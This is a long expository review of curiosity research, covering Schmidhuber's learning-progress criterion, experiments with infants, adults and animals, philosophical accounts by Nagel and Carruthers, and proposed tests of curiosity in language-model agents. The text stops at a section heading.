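In a 2020 study, Poli and colleagues showed eight-month-olds partly predictable patterns. On each trial, a shape appeared in the middle of a screen, vanished, and reappeared in one of four quadrants. Each sequence of up to 15 trials had a favoured quadrant, where the shape reappeared 100, 80 or 60 per cent of the time. In *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) studied 60 children who had done this task as infants.

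This task can separate surprise from information gain. Suppose a learner starts by giving each quadrant a probability of 25 per cent, and raises the top left to 40 per cent after the shape appears there. That first appearance has 2 bits of surprise and about 0.08 bits of information gain. If the shape appears in the top left ten times and then somewhere else, the exception has 3.8 bits of surprise but only about 0.03 bits of information gain, because one exception hardly changes a well-supported expectation. Infants should therefore look longer at the exception if they are drawn to surprise, and at the first appearance if they are drawn to information.

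The infants looked longer when a trial offered more information (p = 0.002), while surprise made no detectable difference (p = 0.37). This is better evidence for the criterion than the experiments with boxes, because it links looking to what the infant could learn. However, the infants also looked longer when the sequence was less predictable, so uncertainty may have attracted them too. The task can't show whether infants look away from noise, because it included no pure noise, in which the shape would be equally likely to appear in any of the four quadrants.

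De Boer and colleagues gave the same children an intelligence test at three and a half, to see whether those whose looking had followed information most closely did better. They had planned to test for a straight-line relationship, and found none (p = 0.27). A more flexible curve explained 22 per cent of the differences in scores, mostly because of the 20 infants who had followed information most closely. The sample is too small to justify using this measure to rank individual infants by curiosity.

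Gerken and colleagues tested the contrast with noise more directly in 2011 and reported that infants attended longer to learnable language patterns than to unlearnable ones. However, *No evidence for an attentional bias towards implicit temporal regularities* describes several experiments in which a stimulus that appeared at regular intervals did not attract extra attention. A steady beat is close to trivial, so the criterion doesn't predict that it will hold attention for long.

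According to *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes*, several studies have found that the highest level of complexity infants prefer rises with age. We would expect this if patterns become trivial once infants have learned them, but younger infants also see less sharply and may miss some of the detail.

### Adults who choose what to study

Ten and colleagues gave 382 adults the kind of choice the criterion describes. They played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn they chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether they were right. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, they had 250 free choices.

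In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food they preferred. In the second family, they differed in two features, only one of which mattered. In the hardest learnable family, the preferred food depended on two features together. In the last family, the game picked the preferred food at random every time. Ten and colleagues told 196 of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could choose as they liked.

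| Family | Share of choices, told to learn | Share of choices, no goal given |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One relevant feature, one irrelevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Both groups did badly on average by Schmidhuber's criterion. The participants who were told to learn chose noise about 92 times out of 250. Those without a goal preferred the easiest family, which soon became trivial. Both groups chose the hardest learnable family less than a quarter of the time.

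The first group had some excuse, because they were asked to learn about all four families and weren't told that one was random. Some had also run out of other things to learn, so it hardly mattered which family they chose next. By Ten and colleagues' counts, 88 of the 196 people in this group mastered all three learnable families, as did 52 of the 186 people without a goal. The article's text gives 36.6 and 29.6 per cent for these two groups, but according to the counts, those are the shares who mastered exactly two, with the groups swapped.

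#### What the model of their choices shows

The averages hide large differences between people, so Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices. It gives family $i$ at time $t$ the attractiveness

$$U_{i,t} = w_{\mathrm{PC}}\,\mathrm{PC}_{i,t} + w_{\mathrm{LP}}\,\mathrm{LP}_{i,t}$$

where PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 tries at that family, and LP, the measure of learning progress, is the difference in that share between the earlier and later parts of those tries. The weights $w$ show how strongly each influenced the person.

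The model with terms for both progress and success rate described people's choices better than a model with either term alone for 71 per cent of those told to learn and 74 per cent of the others. The comparison penalises the extra term, so the improvement isn't just a result of greater flexibility. People's choices seem to depend on their progress as well as their success rate.

But the dependence can be positive or negative. On a normalised scale, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.06 in the group told to learn and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation above 0.6 in both. Many people must therefore have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to leave a family when they were improving. So the better fit shows only that people respond to progress, which doesn't mean that most of them seek it.

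The measure of progress is also noisy. If the two parts contain seven and eight guesses, the difference between them on the random family is typically about 26 percentage points by chance. Someone who judged progress from so few guesses would often see improvement where there was none.

Ten and colleagues then compared people whose choices mainly followed progress with people who mainly sought a low success rate. After about 80 choices, the people who sought a low success rate moved increasingly from the hardest learnable family to the random one, while those who followed progress did not. Of the people who followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Schmidhuber's argument predicts these results. However, Ten and colleagues sorted people by the same choices that determined how much practice they got, so following progress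 may not have caused the better learning.

#### Deciding when to leave

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let adults explore several environments that each produced a learnable but noisy sequence. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more learning progress there. Their choice of where to go next depended on how much progress they expected to make and how new the place looked.

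The same group found a similar combination in children. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 four-year-olds play a hide-and-seek game on a touchscreen. The characters hid in predictable but noisy patterns, and the children could switch to another character at any time. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress, and the children who were more interested in learning progress also learned better.

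These designs separate progress from intermediate uncertainty well, because a sequence stays uncertain after the player has learned what there is to learn. The results support the half of the criterion about leaving what one has mastered. They also show that both progress and novelty attract people, and the criterion doesn't mention novelty.

### Other animals that choose

In *Knowledge and surprise*, Nagel (2023) collects older evidence that many animals explore without any obvious benefit. Rats will cross a floor that gives painful shocks to reach new areas, even when they are neither hungry nor thirsty. Rhesus monkeys will work at a mechanical puzzle with six catches until they can solve it reliably. None of this evidence involves a choice between a learnable pattern and noise.

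*Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* describes an experiment that does offer such a choice. Japanese macaques could touch one of two buttons to make a cartoon puppet pop up from behind a hedge, without a food reward. A steady button always made the puppet appear in nearly the same place, a shifting button made it appear around a centre that moved every five presses, and a random button made it appear anywhere. The monkeys also had sessions without a puppet, which showed which colours and sides they already preferred.

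When the puppet was visible, the monkeys chose the shifting button over the steady one 57.1 per cent of the time, up from 47.5 per cent without a puppet. They chose it over the random button 59.9 per cent of the time, up from 46.4 per cent. Both increases are in the direction the criterion predicts, and in the second comparison the alternative really was noise. But only eight of the eleven monkeys pressed often enough for the first comparison, and only five for the second. If the monkeys had gradually discovered where they could learn, their preference should also have grown with experience. It showed no sign of doing so, though with so few animals the experiment could easily have missed such a change.

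Mice provide evidence against the criterion. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which mice preferred highly variable stimuli. The preference persisted and even increased after the mice were familiar with how the stimuli worked, whereas an animal seeking learning progress should have lost interest.

Kutscher and colleagues trained simulated fruit flies with 20 different intrinsic rewards, including one for learning progress, and compared them with real flies. The simulated flies rewarded for developing a varied set of distinguishable behaviours matched the real ones best. However, the real flies were walking on a ball in the dark with their heads fixed, so they had little to learn about their surroundings. The comparison is therefore better evidence about spontaneous movement than about curiosity.

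### People who choose uncertainty knowingly

The clearest human counterexample is an experiment by Hsee and Ruan (2016), which Nagel describes. Participants were left in a room with trick pens. Ten had red stickers, and the participants knew these would give a mildly painful shock when clicked. Ten had green stickers and were safe. Another ten had yellow stickers and included some of each kind. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green ones combined.

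The participants can't have mistaken the yellow pens for a learnable pattern, because they had been told what the stickers meant. Clicking one yellow pen revealed whether that pen was live but didn't help much in predicting the next. Boredom doesn't explain the result well either, because, as Nagel points out, anyone who only wanted variety could have alternated between red and green pens. The participants apparently wanted to know whether each yellow pen was live, which is specific curiosity. Nagel also cites evidence that people are more curious to see the result of a gamble early when the outcome is more uncertain.

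Modirshanechi, Gerstner and colleagues have studied people who keep returning to a random part of an environment. *Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, lists a 2025 experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues among those in which novelty describes human exploration well. People who seek novelty prefer places they have rarely visited, even if there is nothing to learn there, so they can explore widely and still fail the criterion.

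### When the most useful thing to learn is not the most learnable

People may also depart from the criterion because some knowledge is more useful than other knowledge. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, start from this idea and ask what an agent should explore if it wants to respond correctly in the future. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the agent will need item $k$, and $c_k$ its confidence that it knows the right response. The value of everything it knows is

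$$V = \sum_k p_k c_k$$

Confidence grows with the number of exposures $h_k$, quickly at first and then more slowly: $c_k = 1 - e^{-h_k}$. The agent should be most curious about the item for which one more exposure would add the most value:

$$\frac{dV}{dh_k} = p_k e^{-h_k} = p_k(1 - c_k)$$

If an agent is equally likely to need every item, it is most curious about the item it knows least about. In many environments, though, an agent is more likely to need items it has met often. If $p_k$, the probability of needing item $k$, is proportional to $h_k$, the number of exposures to it, then curiosity is proportional to $h_k e^{-h_k}$. This peaks at one exposure, where confidence is about 63 per cent, so curiosity follows an inverted U and is highest for items the agent partly knows.

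Dubey and Griffiths compare this inverted U with the behaviour of an agent that seeks learning progress, but their equations suggest that seeking progress alone wouldn't produce it. Each exposure raises confidence by about $e^{-h_k}$, so progress is always fastest on the least familiar item. The peak moves to the middle only because familiar items are more useful. An inverted U can therefore appear in an agent that doesn't seek progress for its own sake, which is another reason not to treat one as proof of the criterion.

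The analysis is consistent with the criterion about noise. If more exposure to an item never improves the agent's responses, the item adds no value, however often the agent will meet it. The two differ on which learnable thing to study first.

Dubey and Griffiths tested their prediction on 298 people recruited online. The participants rated their confidence and curiosity about each of 40 trivia questions, and could then spend ten seconds to reveal each answer. Afterwards they took a short quiz and earned eight cents for each correct answer. One group knew that the quiz was more likely to include questions they had felt confident about, and the other knew that the questions would be chosen at random.

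The first group mostly revealed answers they were moderately confident about, and the second mostly those they were least confident about. So people's supposed preference for moderate difficulty can disappear when the usefulness of the answers changes. However, Dubey and Griffiths excluded 78 participants who revealed almost none or almost all of the answers, and the second group's curve was not clearly straight (p = 0.09 for the curvature). The quiz also paid money, so the choices may reflect a wish to earn it as much as curiosity.

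### Which rewards help in which environments

Gruaz and colleagues studied the same question with simulations. They generated environments of 100 places connected by corridors and rooms. Some had a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, some had a room with exits to many distant places, and some had a room where actions had partly random results. Agents explored for 2,000 steps, each driven by one of six intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain.

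Gruaz and colleagues judged the agents by three goals: visiting every place, learning an accurate model of where each action leads, and spreading visits evenly. Across 135 types of environment, agents that sought information gain did best on average at the first two goals, and agents that sought novelty did best at the third. Spreading visits evenly matters in a world that changes. When a valuable reward appeared late and without warning, the agents that sought novelty found it soonest.

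How well novelty worked as a reward depended on the layout. It was among the best rewards for discovering new places when the trap was easy to fall into and the other places were arranged in a line. It was among the worst when the places branched like a tree, because the agent headed for unfamiliar places and left some actions untried. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result in nearly all cases. This mixture resembles the combination that Poli and colleagues found in adults and children, so people's interest in novelty may be sensible even where it departs from the criterion.

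The simulations also show why a short test may fail to identify what drives an agent. In one analysis, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 while the agent was still learning, because both are high for untried actions. They diverged once the agents knew the true probabilities. Agents that sought surprise then spent much of their time in the random room, while those that sought information gain ended up wandering at random. To tell the two motives apart in an animal or a person, an experimenter has to keep observing after the learning is over.

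These agents had perfect memories and planned with everything they had learned. Gruaz and colleagues note that people seem to plan much less in complex environments, so the best reward for a person could be different.

### What to conclude when people fail

A person who spends time on noise may be looking for a pattern that isn't there or may want something other than better predictions. An experimenter can find out which by telling the person that the source is random. If the person then leaves, they were trying to learn and had misjudged the source, but if they stay, they want something else.

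Ten and colleagues' participants didn't have this information. We can reasonably call their long stay with the random family poor curiosity, as long as "poor" only means that it taught them little. Hsee and Ruan's participants knew which pens were uncertain and clicked them anyway. Most people would call that curiosity, perhaps even a vivid case of it, so the better conclusion here is that the criterion is too narrow to cover everything "curiosity" means.

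A tester should decide how to treat such cases before seeing the results. Otherwise, the tester can count every creature that passes as support for the criterion and dismiss every one that fails by saying it isn't very curious, so no experiment could count against the criterion.

Human results are also a useful baseline for judging other agents. In Ten and colleagues' game, people without a goal chose noise nearly a quarter of the time and the easiest family a third of the time. An agent that did the same would fall well short of Schmidhuber's ideal but be about as curious as the average participant.

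## Telling curiosity from behaviour that looks like it

An agent that spends its time on learnable patterns meets Schmidhuber's criterion, whatever its reasons. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, describes curiosity as a hidden state that researchers infer from how an animal or person explores. That inference can be wrong. An agent may meet the criterion for reasons unrelated to learning, and a curious agent may fail to meet it because what it wants to know contains no pattern.

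### Other reasons to visit the learnable room

An agent that can reach a trivial room, a learnable room and a noisy room equally easily may keep going to the learnable one by chance. The usual control is to run an agent that moves at random in the same layout, but an animal's own choices can also rule out chance. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes rats that had just explored one arm of a maze and strongly preferred the other next time, a preference that random movement would not produce.

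The rats may only have liked new things, though, since a learnable room usually has more new sights in it than a room with a steady light. To separate a liking for novelty from an interest in learning progress, a tester can offer something new but trivial, such as a supply of green boxes that each hold a steady light in a colour the agent has never seen. A curious agent may open the first few, since it can't know what they hold. It should then learn to leave green boxes shut, as the agent in Schmidhuber's example learned to open red boxes and ignore blue ones. An agent that seeks novelty has a reason to open every green box, because each colour is new.

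The agent may also visit the learnable room because it contains a task reward. Removing the reward, or changing how much the agent needs it, tests for this. Nagel reports an experiment in which researchers dropped shellfish and plastic toys into octopus tanks. Hungry octopuses were more likely than well-fed ones to explore the shellfish by touch, but hunger made no difference to how often they explored the toys, so they were probably not mistaking the toys for food.

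Learning a lot doesn't show that an agent is curious. The chess program AlphaZero received rewards only for the results of its games, and Nagel calls it completely incurious, yet it became superhuman at chess because learning helped it win. Its successor MuZero scored no points after a million rounds of training in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player who presses buttons at random reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. An incurious agent can therefore look like an eager learner when rewards are frequent.

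An agent that came to the room for a reward won't leave as soon as the reward is removed, because it first has to unlearn its expectation. By the time it leaves, a curious agent may have learned the room's patterns and left too, which would make the two look alike. The tester should therefore keep adding new learnable patterns to the room while waiting.

Finally, the agent may be acting out of habit. If the flashing light was the learnable channel throughout its training, it may go to any flashing light, even after it has stopped learning. An experimenter can test for this by changing which channel is learnable, for example by making the flashes random and giving the coin channel a repeating sequence. A curious agent should move to the coin channel once it has had time to notice the change, while an agent acting out of habit will stay with the flashes.

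The table shows what each motive would lead an agent to choose.

| Motive | A new, trivial pattern appears beside a half-learned one | The task reward in the learnable room disappears | The learnable pattern swaps rooms with a mastered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | The half-learned pattern, after a short look at the new one | The learnable room | The learnable pattern, in its new room |
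| Novelty | The new pattern, while it is new | The room it has seen least | No lasting preference |
| Task reward | Wherever the reward is | No preference, after a delay | Wherever the reward is |
| Random movement | No preference | No preference | No preference |
| Habit | The usual room | The usual room | The usual room |

An agent can have several motives at once. People's choices, for instance, seem to depend on both progress and novelty. Earlier experiments usually mixed together four possible causes of curiosity, including surprise and expected information gain. *Quantifying Curiosity*, by Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, uses a mathematical model of learning to separate them.

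It is also debatable whether novelty seeking is a rival to curiosity or a simple form of it. Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer, in *Motivated Cognition*, propose that curiosity is a family of mechanisms that evolved to steer agents towards what they can learn. Some are simple rules based on novelty or surprise, and others involve monitoring one's own mind. On this view, an agent that opens every green box has a crude kind of curiosity that works badly in this world. The tester can still report that the agent follows novelty, which will help predict what it does elsewhere.

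An agent that passes every control in the table may still not want to learn for the sake of learning. Someone who expects to earn money from a quiz might make all the same choices. A tester can remove a known payment but can't rule out every other motive. Some researchers therefore look for the right mechanism as well as the right behaviour. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) does this for language-model agents.

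### Wanting to know one particular thing

Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it. A friend who asks how it landed will gain one bit of information, which won't help predict the next toss. Most people would still call the friend curious. This is specific curiosity, which the economist George Loewenstein described as "the desire for a particular piece of information".

Berlyne distinguished exploring to find a specific piece of information from exploring to relieve boredom, and doubted that the second had much to do with curiosity. An agent that goes wherever its predictions are improving fits neither description well, because it explores in order to learn but isn't looking for a specific piece of information.

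*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on people, animals and machines to identify what agents that only look curious lack. Its running example is a reader who buys a novel from a corner bookstore, finishes it within a week and goes straight back for another. The reader doesn't buy the same book again, because they know how it ends, but they like the bookstore more after every visit.

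The situation that makes someone curious can differ from the one that satisfies their curiosity. In one detective story, a character notices a splash of dark fluid on a white wall. The reader can wonder how it got there because they already understand what walls and fluids are. The philosopher Ilhan Inan calls such a known unknown an *inostensible concept*, and the thing it refers to its referent. A page later, a waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup at the wall, which the reader could not have learned by rereading the first passage.

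Ady and colleagues list five properties:

1. *Directedness towards inostensible referents.* A curious learner acts to get the missing information. In one experiment, researchers put a trivia question beside a lift and a note that the answer was in the stairwell, and more people used the stairs.
2. *Cessation when satisfied.* The wish ends once the learner has the answer. Ady and colleagues found little direct evidence for this, although in one study people who had seen only a blurred picture reported more curiosity than people who had then seen the clear version.
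3. *Voluntary exposure.* Learners look for situations that will make them curious, such as puzzles and mystery novels.
4. *Transience.* Curiosity ends when something else takes the learner's attention. People who had failed to solve a puzzle made more effort to get the solution if the offer came immediately than if it came a day later.
5. *Coherent long-term learning.* Curiosity favours questions connected to what the learner already knows, so the answers build on each other.

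*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of a mug whose writing continues out of sight. A person who wants to read the rest turns the mug, but an agent given an intrinsic reward for finding the first view interesting has a reason to return to that view.

This objection is strong against rewards for novelty or surprise. It is weaker against Schmidhuber's 1991 design, in which mastered situations stop producing reward and the controller can learn where to go next. Even so, the agent is looking for any progress it can make. If another object offered faster progress, it would abandon the mug and lose nothing by its own standard.

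#### The grid-world bookstore

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with the first three properties. It can stay still or move sideways, up or diagonally up on an 11-by-11 grid. When it leaves the top, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row. The central square represents the bookstore. Each time the agent enters it, the program picks a random target near the top of the grid to represent the answer to a new question.

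The agent keeps two sets of values. The temporary values, $V_{\text{curious}}$, are zero at the target and more negative further away, so they guide the agent straight there. The program erases them when it arrives. The lasting values, $V$, guide the agent at all other times. After moving from square $x$ to square $x'$, the agent updates them as follows:

$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma V(x') - V(x) - V_{\text{curious}}(x)\right]$$

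Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $R$ the task reward, which is always zero in this world. Without the last term, this is a standard learning rule. Because $V_{\text{curious}}$ is never positive, subtracting it raises the lasting value of squares the agent crosses while it is curious. The central square gains the most because each search starts there, where the agent is farthest from the target. The target gains nothing when the agent reaches it.

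Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the agent came to prefer the central square to any particular target. It learned to go there directly from the bottom row, while the values of the target squares stayed near zero.

In a wider grid, where the agent no longer reappeared at a fixed point, the method sometimes failed. In one run the agent visited the central square only twice, then spent most of its time in an area where there was nothing to find. To a tester it would have looked intent on this area, but it stayed because the squares had kept some of their value from when it crossed them on the way to an earlier target.

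The experiment shows that an agent can keep a temporary goal separate from a lasting preference, but not that the agent wants to know something. Ady and colleagues supplied a perfect map and the module that decides when the agent is curious and where the answer lies. The target square contains no information, so reaching it teaches the agent nothing about its world. The researchers present the agent as an illustration and leave open how a machine could recognise a gap in its own knowledge.

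#### A reply from Schmidhuber's side

A defender of the criterion can accept that the friend who asks about the coin is curious, because the criterion is for deciding where a learner should spend its learning time and doesn't have to define every wish to know. Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity and the dynamics of optimal exploration*, similarly distinguish theories of curiosity as a "desire to know" from theories of it as a "drive to learn". *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) takes the second view, following Schmidhuber.

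Some specific curiosity also fits the criterion better than curiosity about the covered coin does. Learning who committed the murder in a detective story can make sense of many earlier details, and a reader who remembers them can then describe them more briefly, which is compression progress. The covered coin remains an exception because its result explains nothing else.

The criterion does explain why curious people, as Nagel observes, aren't constantly tempted to toss coins. The desire to know leaves this puzzling, because anyone can create a new unknown by tossing a coin. Curious people may want to know the result of one toss, but they don't treat a stream of tosses as worth their time.

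The reply therefore works, although it limits what a tester can conclude. An agent that fails the criterion has used its learning time badly but may still be curious about particular things. A tester can check by looking for directed searches that stop when the agent has its answer.

### Nagel: a desire for knowledge, with surprise as the reward

Philosophers disagree about what a curious creature wants. In a 2023 lecture, Nagel defends the traditional answer that it wants knowledge for its own sake. She understands knowledge as a state of mind that, unlike belief, can only have true content.

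Nagel uses Schmidhuber's example of a white-noise screen to show that the target of curiosity is not information in Shannon's sense. A creature driven to seek such information should find the screen fascinating, but the screen contains no regularity that anyone could come to know.

A rat presumably has no concept of knowledge, so Nagel has to explain how it could seek any. She proposes that surprise acts as the reward. Animals learn by correcting their predictions, so they gain knowledge when events violate their expectations. A rat that enjoys surprise will therefore gain knowledge without having to think about knowledge. Nagel compares surprise, as a signal whose purpose is to gain knowledge, with the signal behind thirst. Cells in the brain respond to the concentration of the fluid around them, but the purpose of thirst is to keep the whole body supplied with water.

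This resembles Schmidhuber's 1990 reward and has the same problem with noise. Nagel says white noise is unsurprising because a viewer has no particular expectation about the next image. That may be true of the screen or a fair coin, but it isn't true of the coin that lands heads four times in five. An observer with nothing left to learn about that coin will still expect heads and be surprised by tails.

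Nagel also suggests that animals learn to give up small surprises for actions that lead to more surprise later. But the biased coin never runs out of surprises either. She accepts that people sometimes get stuck flipping channels or playing pointless games, and mentions that some artificial agents receive rewards for improvement instead of error. Her account would fit the criterion better if improvement were the reward signal, and she would not have to change her claim about what curiosity is for.

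The covered coin raises the opposite problem. Looking at it provides knowledge, which fits her view that curiosity is a desire for knowledge. But a person who thinks heads and tails are equally likely should not be surprised by either, so here the desire for knowledge explains the behaviour better than the reward she proposes.

### Carruthers: curiosity without a concept of knowledge

In *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), Peter Carruthers objects to defining curiosity as a desire for knowledge. If wanting something requires a concept of it, a curious cat would need a concept of its own mind. We would then have to either deny that cats are curious or credit them with a self-awareness for which there is no good evidence.

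He proposes instead that curiosity is directed at a question about the world. A lost bee, for example, is in a state whose content is the question of *where the hive is*, and that state makes it search. The bee represents places and its hive but doesn't need to represent knowing.

Carruthers also describes what could start such a search. When a cat meets a new mechanical toy, groups of neurons that stand for a mouse, a ball and other familiar things become active and compete. Another group, which stands for "not known", gains strength when none of the familiar ones fits. If it wins, the cat approaches and pats the toy. Carruthers agrees with the traditional view that this group's activity carries information about the cat's own ignorance, but the cat needs no model of its mind to use that information.

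He later dropped the questions as well. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* points out that a single landmark would answer the question of what is nearby, yet a young rat in a new maze keeps exploring, and its interest fades gradually. In the newer theory, the signal of ignorance directly triggers urges to approach, sniff or watch, and makes those actions attractive. The animal is then rewarded in proportion to how much it learns and how relevant that information is. Such an animal should lose interest in noise, even though the noise remains unfamiliar, because looking at it would stop being rewarding.

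One of Nagel's objections to the version with questions is that curiosity doesn't always begin with something the animal fails to recognise. Her example of rats that explored fresh bedding before eating, after a day without food, is not very strong, since fresh bedding may well smell unfamiliar. Her example of a sealed envelope is better, because the envelope looks the same after three days on the hall table while the wish to open it keeps growing. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* suggests that such curiosity may arise in the same way as a wandering thought, but says such cases are harder to explain.

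She also argues that if curiosity ends when the animal stops hesitating, a false belief would satisfy it just as well as knowledge would. Her own account has the same problem because, as she acknowledges, an illusion can also be surprising. In both accounts, the reward usually accompanies knowledge but can occur without it.

Carruthers and Nagel are closer than their definitions suggest. Carruthers agrees that the function of curiosity is to gain knowledge, and Nagel agrees that an animal can be curious without reflecting on its mind. They mainly disagree about whether a creature can want something it cannot represent. *Curious to Know* (Haziza, 2022) defends a refined version of the view that curiosity is a desire to know against the view that the content of curiosity is a question.

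#### What this means for animals and machines

Under both accounts, many animals could be curious, including rats, octopuses and perhaps bees. Nagel's account requires an animal that can be surprised and finds surprise rewarding. The motoric theory requires a signal of ignorance that prompts investigation, and a reward for learning. Carruthers sees no objection in principle to insects having both.

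Nagel applies her account to machines, arguing that a well-trained reinforcement-learning agent can have knowledge because its estimate of the best move remains stable only if it is correct. On her account, AlphaZero has knowledge without curiosity, and an agent also rewarded for surprise has a form of both. Carruthers's papers concern animals, but a machine could have the parts his later theory describes. The 1991 agent comes close, because its confidence module serves as the signal of ignorance and its reward for improvement as the reward for learning. The grid-world agent is not curious under either theory, because it learns nothing when it reaches its target.

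Neither account makes behaviour a test of whether the agent feels anything. Nagel writes that animals without any understanding of knowledge "can still feel surprise", but she speaks of mental states in artificial agents partly for simplicity. She says readers who think only living things have minds can treat these agents as models of minds. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* says the representations it discusses need not be conscious.

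Even in people, behaviour doesn't settle what curiosity feels like. Ady and colleagues describe a dispute about whether it is unpleasant, as Loewenstein thought, and note that researchers find it hard to separate an unpleasant feeling from other reasons to seek an answer. Their agent loses one point for each step before it reaches the target, which is a counterpart to the unpleasantness. They say the agent could behave in a recognisably curious way without this penalty.

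## Testing language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Engineers turn one into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running a search, and adds the results to the text. The model's context is the text it can draw on at any moment.

Schmidhuber's criterion is harder to apply to a language-model agent than to an agent in a grid world, partly because the language model has already learned many patterns in training. Suppose a command prints the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A network that starts from random weights can learn this pattern, but a language model recognises it after a few terms, so the pattern is trivial for it. Its predictions still improve over those few terms, and a tester could easily mistake this recall for learning.

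Most measures of learning progress compare a network before and after training, but a language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed while it acts. When they do, anything the agent learns has to show in how it uses its context or in notes it keeps elsewhere.

Finally, nobody has listed what a language-model agent could learn from its environment, so a tester can't tell how much time it spent on learnable patterns. The designer of a grid world knows which rooms contain a pattern, but an agent exploring a large codebase could learn how the code responds to commands, which parts tend to break, or what habits its programmers had.

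### The claim that current agents only sample

In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Alfonso Amayuelas, Schmidhuber and colleagues argue that current language-model agents don't explore curiously. During use, a model's weights define a fixed function that turns a context into probabilities for the next word or part of a word. Developers can get more varied behaviour by choosing unlikely words more often, generating many answers and keeping the best, or adding documents to the context. These methods change the function's input or how the system samples from its output, but they don't change the function itself.

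Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents that investigate a new material, and they call only the second curious. The first generates many different hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The second keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the possible experiments, and runs the most informative experiment. It then updates its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

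They list five commitments that a system should meet before anyone calls it curious, and propose behavioural tests for four of them.

| Commitment | What the agent has to do | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the environment will respond to its actions | The agent predicts an outcome before acting, and the tester checks it |
| Update from interaction | Improve its predictions because of what it observes in this episode | Error on unseen outcomes falls more than for a control agent without the observations |
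| Act to learn | Choose actions where it expects its predictions to improve | Among actions equally useful for the task, it prefers the informative one, and stops doing so when the tester removes the intrinsic signal |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left its context | Accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing the agent's stored notes as well |
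| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what to predict | None |

An agent needs the first four to count as curious about a subject someone has given it, and all five to count as curious in an open-ended way. The predictions can be anywhere in the system, including hypotheses written in plain English.

Some methods that their developers describe as curiosity do not meet the requirement to predict the environment. One of them rewards a model for responses to which it assigns low probability, but a response can be improbable without giving the agent any information about the world. Systems that only store memories of past attempts also fail the requirement, because they do not score predictions or choose actions to improve them.

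The control agent in the second test is the most useful idea here for a tester because it separates prior knowledge from new learning. Suppose an agent predicts 75 per cent of outcomes correctly after exploring, and an identical agent that saw nothing predicts 60 per cent. Exploration accounts for only 15 points, and the model could already predict the rest.

#### Computation or behaviour

Amayuelas and colleagues treat curiosity as a property of what a system computes rather than how it behaves. If engineers built the predictor and the rule for choosing actions as separate parts, a reader can check whether the design meets the commitments. If the relevant computation may be happening inside a network, a tester has to rely on the behavioural tests. Passing them shows that the system behaves as the commitments require, but not how it produces that behaviour. Until someone has run the tests,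 Amayuelas and colleagues want people to say that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying the system isn't curious.

Their main claim is stronger than this rule allows. A model that chooses experiments through its own reasoning could be doing the relevant computation inside the network, so without tests they can say only that nobody has shown it to be curious. The third test is also hard to run on such a model because it has no separate intrinsic signal to remove.

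Schmidhuber's criterion is easier to apply, because a tester can judge from outside which patterns an agent prefers.

### Does learning within the context count?

The strongest objection to the paper's claim is that a model can learn without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a command returns "up" for made-up words that end in a vowel and "down" for all others. A model can only guess without examples, but with thirty in its context it may get nearly every new word right. Its prediction error has fallen because of what it observed, which is learning progress by the usual definition.

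Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this. They grant that in-context learning can meet the first two commitments, but argue that on its own it fails the next two. The agent chooses actions based on its task rather than on how much it expects its predictions to improve, and it loses what it learned when the observations drop out of the context. They add that changing the prompt or the sampling can't fix either failure.

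The argument from the fixed function is the weakest part of their case. The 1991 agent also followed a fixed function, if we count its learning rule as part of the function, because the same history of observations and random choices would always produce the same weights and the same next action. The two systems differ in where they store what they have learned. If a list of hypotheses in English can count as storage, as they accept, it is hard to see why the context should not count too while it lasts.

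Their claim about how agents choose actions may be true of many current agents, but it is a claim about behaviour, and they report no experiment that tests it. A developer could prompt an agent to predict the result of each possible action and take the one it would learn the most from. If the agent did so reliably, prompting would have fixed the failure.

The demand for lasting memory seems too strict as well. A person who couldn't form new long-term memories could still spend an hour exploring a puzzle, moving on from each part as they understood it, and most people would call that curious. The paper's summary requires only that the agent keep its improvement throughout the episode, which is possible with a long enough context. Retention beyond the context matters for an agent that works for weeks, and a tester should report it separately.

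### Do agents use what they find?

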